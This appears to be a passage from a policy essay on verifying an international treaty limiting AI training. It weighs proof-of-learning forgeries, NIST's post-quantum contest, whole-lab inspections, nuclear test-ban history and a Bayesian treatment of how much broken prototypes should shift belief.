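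Scher and Thiergart add a method that needs neither transcripts nor informers. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from a chatbot, but not the gradients that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could enforce the limit with modified network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing the prover's code. The limit would hamper some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and might fail if developers learn to train with much less communication.

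Without transcripts, a treaty could still limit how many chips a state has and how many of them can work together. Rules about which data or methods a state uses in permitted training would be much harder to enforce, and inspectors would need secure chips or an insider to do it.

### How ready these methods are

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that a state could probably get around the chip-based and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list. As of early 2025, most of those problems were receiving little or no work. Only the layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation.

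Scher and Thiergart likewise write that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research. Their rough estimates include these:

| Method | Time until ready |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year |
| Visits to data centres to count chips | Under 1 year |
| Continuous monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | 1–5 years |
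| Chips that prove their location by how fast they answer signals | 2–4 years |
| Secure monitoring processors fitted beside existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test one version, then time to make and fit them |
| Equally secure monitoring built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |

The methods they expect to be ready within a year don't involve transcripts. Partial re-running requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order", and access to code that a government might guard as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Even so, they think states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement soon if they had to, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. They assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

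In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. That month, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American and Chinese governments would hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. A few days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

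## The skeptic's argument, premise by premise

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed on talks and a channel for AI incidents, but neither comes with any means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). They are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. If the two governments ever agreed to limit training, each would want to know whether the other was complying, and the broken proof-of-learning schemes are an obvious reason to doubt that it could find out.

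Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have repeatedly broken published schemes for verifying training.
2. A treaty's scheme would be similar to those schemes in the ways that matter.
3. A state that broke the treaty's scheme might keep this secret until it had used the break.
4. The treaty would depend on that scheme.

The skeptic concludes that a working prototype is weak evidence that anyone could enforce a treaty. Someone can accept this and still think an AI treaty is enforceable for other reasons. The premises don't support the much stronger claim that AI treaties are impossible to verify.

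### Who doubts verification, and why

The published skeptics mostly have other reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg claim proprietary models make effective verification impossible, but they spend more time on China's intentions. They expect American courts to hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies ignore it. They also think China, which is behind in models and chips, would gain from slowing everyone else down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control.

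Versailles is an odd example for an argument about verification. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves write, the other parties knew about the German violations and lacked the political will to respond, so better inspections would not have helped. They propose instead that the United States deny its adversaries advanced AI technology. That policy requires some of the same information as a treaty, because nobody can enforce export controls without knowing where the chips go.

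Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, doubts that verification would work now. He expects a deadly AI disaster to push Trump and Xi into direct negotiations, after which the US would have to make sure that China had stopped. "Today we do not have the verification technology" to do that confidently, he told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He and his brother Edouard want the US to get enforcement tools ready. Harris also calls a formal treaty a non-starter, for the non-technical reason that the Senate would have to ratify it.

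The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes binding commitments and "verifiable metrics", partly out of concern that the US might restrain itself while its competitor did not. Reliable verification would reduce that concern.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) summarizes the technical version of the skeptics' case and rejects it. According to the skeptics, states would refuse any monitoring that leaked their secrets, and monitoring that protects secrets isn't yet robust. A determined government could fake its declared work, extract the secret keys from chips, or use lasers to flip bits inside them. An international slowdown might then have to wait for years of research.

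### How much the broken schemes show

The premise about broken schemes is historically accurate, but failed attacks usually go unpublished, so the literature probably makes the schemes look easier to break than they are. On the other hand, few people besides their designers seem to have attacked the newer schemes, so the fact that these remain unbroken is weak evidence that they are secure.

Forgers mostly exploited the same two weaknesses, the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise and its predictable choice of segments to check. Nobody has published a quick way to construct a genuine training history for a deep network's finished weights.

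Chang and colleagues expect people to lose confidence in proof-of-learning if new forgeries keep appearing. They propose sorting attacks into those that existing schemes already catch, those beyond any realistic forger, and those in between, which a new scheme must detect. They accept that this sorting requires assumptions, but argue that stating them clearly shows where to improve. Researchers could then trace a later break to a false assumption.

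The record gives good reason to distrust an untested scheme. It is weaker evidence about whether a scheme could eventually hold up, so it helps to look at a field where many schemes broke and some didn't.

### The contest for quantum-resistant cryptography

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for cryptography that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break the methods that have long protected internet traffic. NIST accepted 69 entries into the first round, and cryptographers spent years attacking them in public. By July 2020, 15 were left.

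Researchers broke two of those in 2022. Rainbow was a finalist for digital signatures until Ward Beullens recovered a secret key for its smallest version in about a weekend on a laptop. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, in about an hour on a single processor core.

Both schemes added structure to an older mathematical problem to make it more practical, and the attacks exploited that structure. The older problems remain unbroken. Proof-of-learning has a similar history so far. The tolerance and the partial checks made it practical, and most forgeries exploited one or the other.

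NIST published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024, all based on entries other than SIKE and Rainbow. The failure of those two did not mean the field was hopeless. The contest exposed weak entries before people relied on them, as it was supposed to.

Skeptics can also draw on this history. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the idea behind SIKE from 2011, and both survived more than four years in the contest. The attack on SIKE used a theorem published in 1997. Long survival is good evidence that a scheme is secure, but a scheme that has survived for years can still be broken within hours.

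Baker and colleagues list a NIST contest as one way to test proposals for AI verification. It would be harder to run, for several reasons:

- **Attackers.** NIST's entries attracted cryptographers from around the world, who could build on decades of work on the underlying problems. A handful of academic teams produced nearly all the published attacks on training verification.
- **Targets.** Each NIST entry had an exact specification, and recovering a secret key settled the matter. In proof-of-learning the verifier chooses many of the settings, which is why Fang and colleagues could argue that Zhang and colleagues had only beaten a badly configured version.
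- **Scale.** A researcher can attack a full-size cryptographic scheme on a laptop. Most experiments on training verification used small models, and few outsiders could afford to attack a check on a frontier run.
- **Subject.** A cryptographic scheme makes a claim about mathematics. A treaty's scheme also makes claims about buildings, chips and cables.
- **Replacement.** Browsers can switch to a new algorithm in a software update, and many combine a new method with an old one so that an attacker has to break both. Two rival governments might need months to agree on a replacement, and one of them might like the broken version.

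NIST's record therefore shows that early breaks are normal in a field that later succeeds. It doesn't show that training verification will succeed, because training verification schemes haven't yet been through the years of attack that made NIST's standards credible.

### How similar a treaty's scheme would be

Advocates can reply that a treaty would not use the 2021 scheme, and that exact repetition, random checks and a public seed would remove the weaknesses most published forgeries exploited. The second premise is largely false if "similar in the ways that matter" means relying on the same assumptions.

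But a new scheme brings new assumptions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs that are mathematically sound, but their design depends on a physical device. If the prover produced all the evidence itself, it could make up a consistent set of commitments for a computation that never happened. They therefore want an independent witness, preferably an inspector-owned tap on the cables between machines.

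They also describe a cheaper version, in which the prover's own network cards sign a record of the traffic. They consider this weaker against an opponent who can tamper with the cards' software or supply chain, as a state probably could. Neither version records the traffic between chips inside one machine.

Nobody has published an attack on these devices in a training cluster, because nobody has built the system. The same is true of inspectors' tests of whether a state's secret training code does what it appears to do. So a treaty's scheme would probably not fail the way proof-of-learning did, but it could fail in ways nobody has explored. That is enough to support the skeptic's modest conclusion, although it's a weaker reason than "these things always get broken".

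### Breaks that stay secret

A cryptographer who breaks a contest entry wants to publish, but a state that learned to forge training logs would gain most by keeping it secret. Such secrets can last for years. The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government adopted in 1977, knew by 1974 of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency, and outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, described this in 1994.

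If the verification method were public, a state's engineers could also build a copy and test forgeries on it until one passed. They would lose little from failed attempts, which nobody else would see.

Random checks after a commitment still help, provided that false steps fail when inspectors rerun them. A treaty could also require states to keep their logs for years, so that inspectors could re-examine old runs whenever someone published a new attack. Anti-doping laboratories do this with stored samples, so cheats can never be quite sure they have got away with it.

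For AI, though, late detection may not help much. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that a regime provides no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

The other defence is to find the breaks first. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded red team (a group paid to attack the system) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes this work. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the field. Daley recommends publishing some of this testing and giving the more sensitive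 part to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would protect the methods and release its conclusions and their uncertainty.

The members of a joint panel would come from the governments that might want to cheat, so an expert who noticed a flaw could tell their own government instead of the panel. Red teams make an undiscovered flaw less likely but can't show that the other side hasn't found one, so this premise stands. But it applies to every verification method, and it matters less if the treaty doesn't depend on any single one.

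### Whether a treaty would depend on the scheme

The fourth premise is the one that advocates dispute most directly. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, think states could verify a slowdown without any new technology by putting human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They call this whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have:

- physical access to the companies and data centres;
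- read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use;
- permission to question employees;
- AI systems to search all this material for possible violations.

AI companies already record much of what the inspectors would need, including the jobs that run on their chips. Inspectors could look at the largest jobs first and ask what they were for. The transcript schemes work badly for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, but inspectors could compare a model's abilities before and after that stage to see which skills the training data targeted.

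Finding hidden sites is a separate problem. Choussat and Khoja propose getting production and sales records from the main chip makers, comparing the totals with the declared data centres, and checking satellite images and electricity use.

The plan asks governments to reveal nearly everything, which the transcript schemes were supposed to avoid. Choussat and Khoja reply that there isn't much secrecy left to lose, because employees move between companies and publish research, and spies can bribe insiders or hack networks. That may be true of today's companies, but a government that has decided to guard its AI work might disagree. It might also run military projects in the same buildings.

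They compare the plan with the nuclear inspections in which Russians and Americans counted each other's warheads by hand. Unlike a warhead, which is a physical object, a work log is text that the inspected side's own systems produce. Inspectors might still catch a false log, because many people and records would have to agree with it. But a state that controlled the company could keep a forbidden project out of the logs and away from the employees the inspectors met.

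Choussat and Khoja think that if the plan fell through, either country could still slow the other through export controls, sabotage of suppliers, or cyberattacks on training runs. A government that did this would be coercing its rival instead of verifying its claims, and would rely on spies to know when to act.

Whether a treaty must rely on training transcripts depends mostly on how much access governments will allow. Checking transcripts is a useful extra if inspectors can go everywhere, but if governments insist on secrecy, verification has to rely on those checks much more, especially for rules about data and methods.

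The history of nuclear testing shows how hard it is to agree on access. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and the two sides had other disputes too. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections were also an opportunity for espionage. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a scientist. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

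### From a working prototype to a verifiable treaty

The opposite inference is that a treaty is verifiable because a prototype works. Few advocates state it so directly. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they don't claim that the technical methods are ready. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call verification of frontier training "possible" in their title, but note that the figures for their own design are targets they haven't yet measured.

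In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

A prototype doesn't establish several steps in the inference. The first is that the method will scale. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation to check the work of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, while a frontier data centre may contain 100,000 chips. A method that works on a rack could fail on a large cluster because of faulty hardware or because the traffic is too heavy to record.

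Next, the prototype has to work against someone trying to defeat it. A demonstration with a cooperative prover mostly shows that honest provers can pass, as they could under the 2021 scheme.

The prototype also has to check what the treaty restricts. Amodo acknowledges that some of its tools can verify only one kind of claim, and asks governments and companies to say which claims matter most. A tool that shows a cluster is only answering users' questions can't show inspectors what data went into a training run elsewhere.

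Even an excellent prototype might not lead to an agreement. Daley describes a loop in which better monitoring makes a deal harder to reach:

1. Software that can detect a forbidden training run can also learn other things from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips.
2. The monitored state, fearing this, restricts what it shares.
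3. Less data means more uncertainty, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, and the fear of espionage grows.

Zero-knowledge proofs address part of this problem, but they can't stop a state from combining the results with satellite images, hiring records and intercepted messages. Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side be able to verify what the inspectors kept. He writes that whether this would work against a state is still conjecture.

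His argument is a warning about incentives. Nobody has observed the loop in AI negotiations, because there have been no negotiations on limits. The treaty's purpose also matters. Daley considers a deal under which states declare large training runs in advance, so that neither side is taken by surprise. A missed violation would do less damage under this deal than under a cap on capabilities, so a less reliable check might be good enough. He adds that a state that expects a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join even this deal.

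Advocates also appeal to history. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told the Center for Humane Technology that seismic monitoring made agreements such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible. His claim has considerable merit, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of that treaty. But the scientists worked within an existing system of arms control, and the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force.

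Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verification method has to exist before negotiations begin, and cite the inspections that back the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. They also mention a counterexample, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime. So states sometimes sign agreements they can't check, but such agreements are easier to break. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

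Other advocates claim less for the technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, and they assess verification under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't need trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both positions fit the history of test bans, where better monitoring widened the range of possible agreements but politicians still had to choose one.

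Both sides of a debate can also misuse technical evidence. A nuclear test in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions that made this kind of concealment easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. The effect was real, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science. Forged training logs could be misused in the same way in a debate about AI, with one side presenting every forgery as proof that verification is hopeless and the other dismissing each one as irrelevant outside the laboratory.

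### How far the evidence should move someone

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. All the numbers in this example are invented. Here, "feasible" means that somebody could build a check on training logs that a state could not defeat. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that this is feasible.

Researchers then break an early prototype. Early prototypes nearly always break, so suppose that the probability of this was 0.9 if a robust check is feasible and 0.99 if it isn't. The new belief is

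(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.27 / 0.963 ≈ 28%

The reader should hardly change their mind, because the break was almost certain either way.

Now suppose that a mature scheme survives years of well-funded attack. Give this a probability of 0.5 if a robust check is feasible, since this particular scheme might still be flawed, and 0.05 if it isn't, since the attackers might miss something. The new belief is

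(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

If the mature scheme breaks instead, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.95, and the belief falls to about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Starting belief | Early prototype breaks | Mature scheme survives | Mature scheme breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 53% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 81% | 18% |
| 60% | 58% | 94% | 44% |

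The ratio between the two probabilities determines how much each observation changes the odds. For the early break it is 0.9 / 0.99, or about 0.91, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. For the survival it is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, which multiplies the odds tenfold. Someone who thinks a sound approach would usually have worked the first time would use a number lower than 0.9. With 0.5, the early break lowers a 30% belief to about 18%.

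The result for a surviving scheme depends heavily on the 0.05. SIKE and Rainbow both survived years of attack before they were broken, which is a reason to choose a higher number. With 0.2, the belief rises only to 52%.

Secret breaks have a similar effect. A scheme appears to survive if nobody breaks it or if whoever breaks it keeps quiet. If attackers hide one break in ten, the probability of apparent survival rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when a robust check is feasible, and from 0.05 to 0.145 when it isn't. Seeing a scheme survive then raises the belief that a robust check is feasible to 62% instead of 81%. If they hide one in four, the belief reaches only 48%. Open red teams help because they make it more likely that the first people to find a flaw will publish it.

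Several early breaks count as cumulative evidence only if they are independent. Ten independent breaks would reduce a 30% probability to about 14%. The published forgeries don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, because many exploit the same tolerance.

The same arithmetic applies to the advocate's prototype. Suppose a demonstration with a cooperative prover succeeds with probability 0.95 if a robust check is feasible and 0.8 if it isn't. A success then raises a 30% belief that a robust check is feasible to about 34%, so it is about as uninformative as an early break.

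A treaty might be verifiable without the check on logs, so the probability that it is verifiable also depends on other methods. Suppose there is a 40% chance that inspectors with good access could verify the treaty on their own, independently of whether the log check works. If the log check has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Accounting for the broken prototype lowers this to 57%. Raising the inspectors' chance from 40% to 60% would instead increase it from 58% to 72%, so in this example the reader's view of how much access governments will grant matters far more than the broken prototype.
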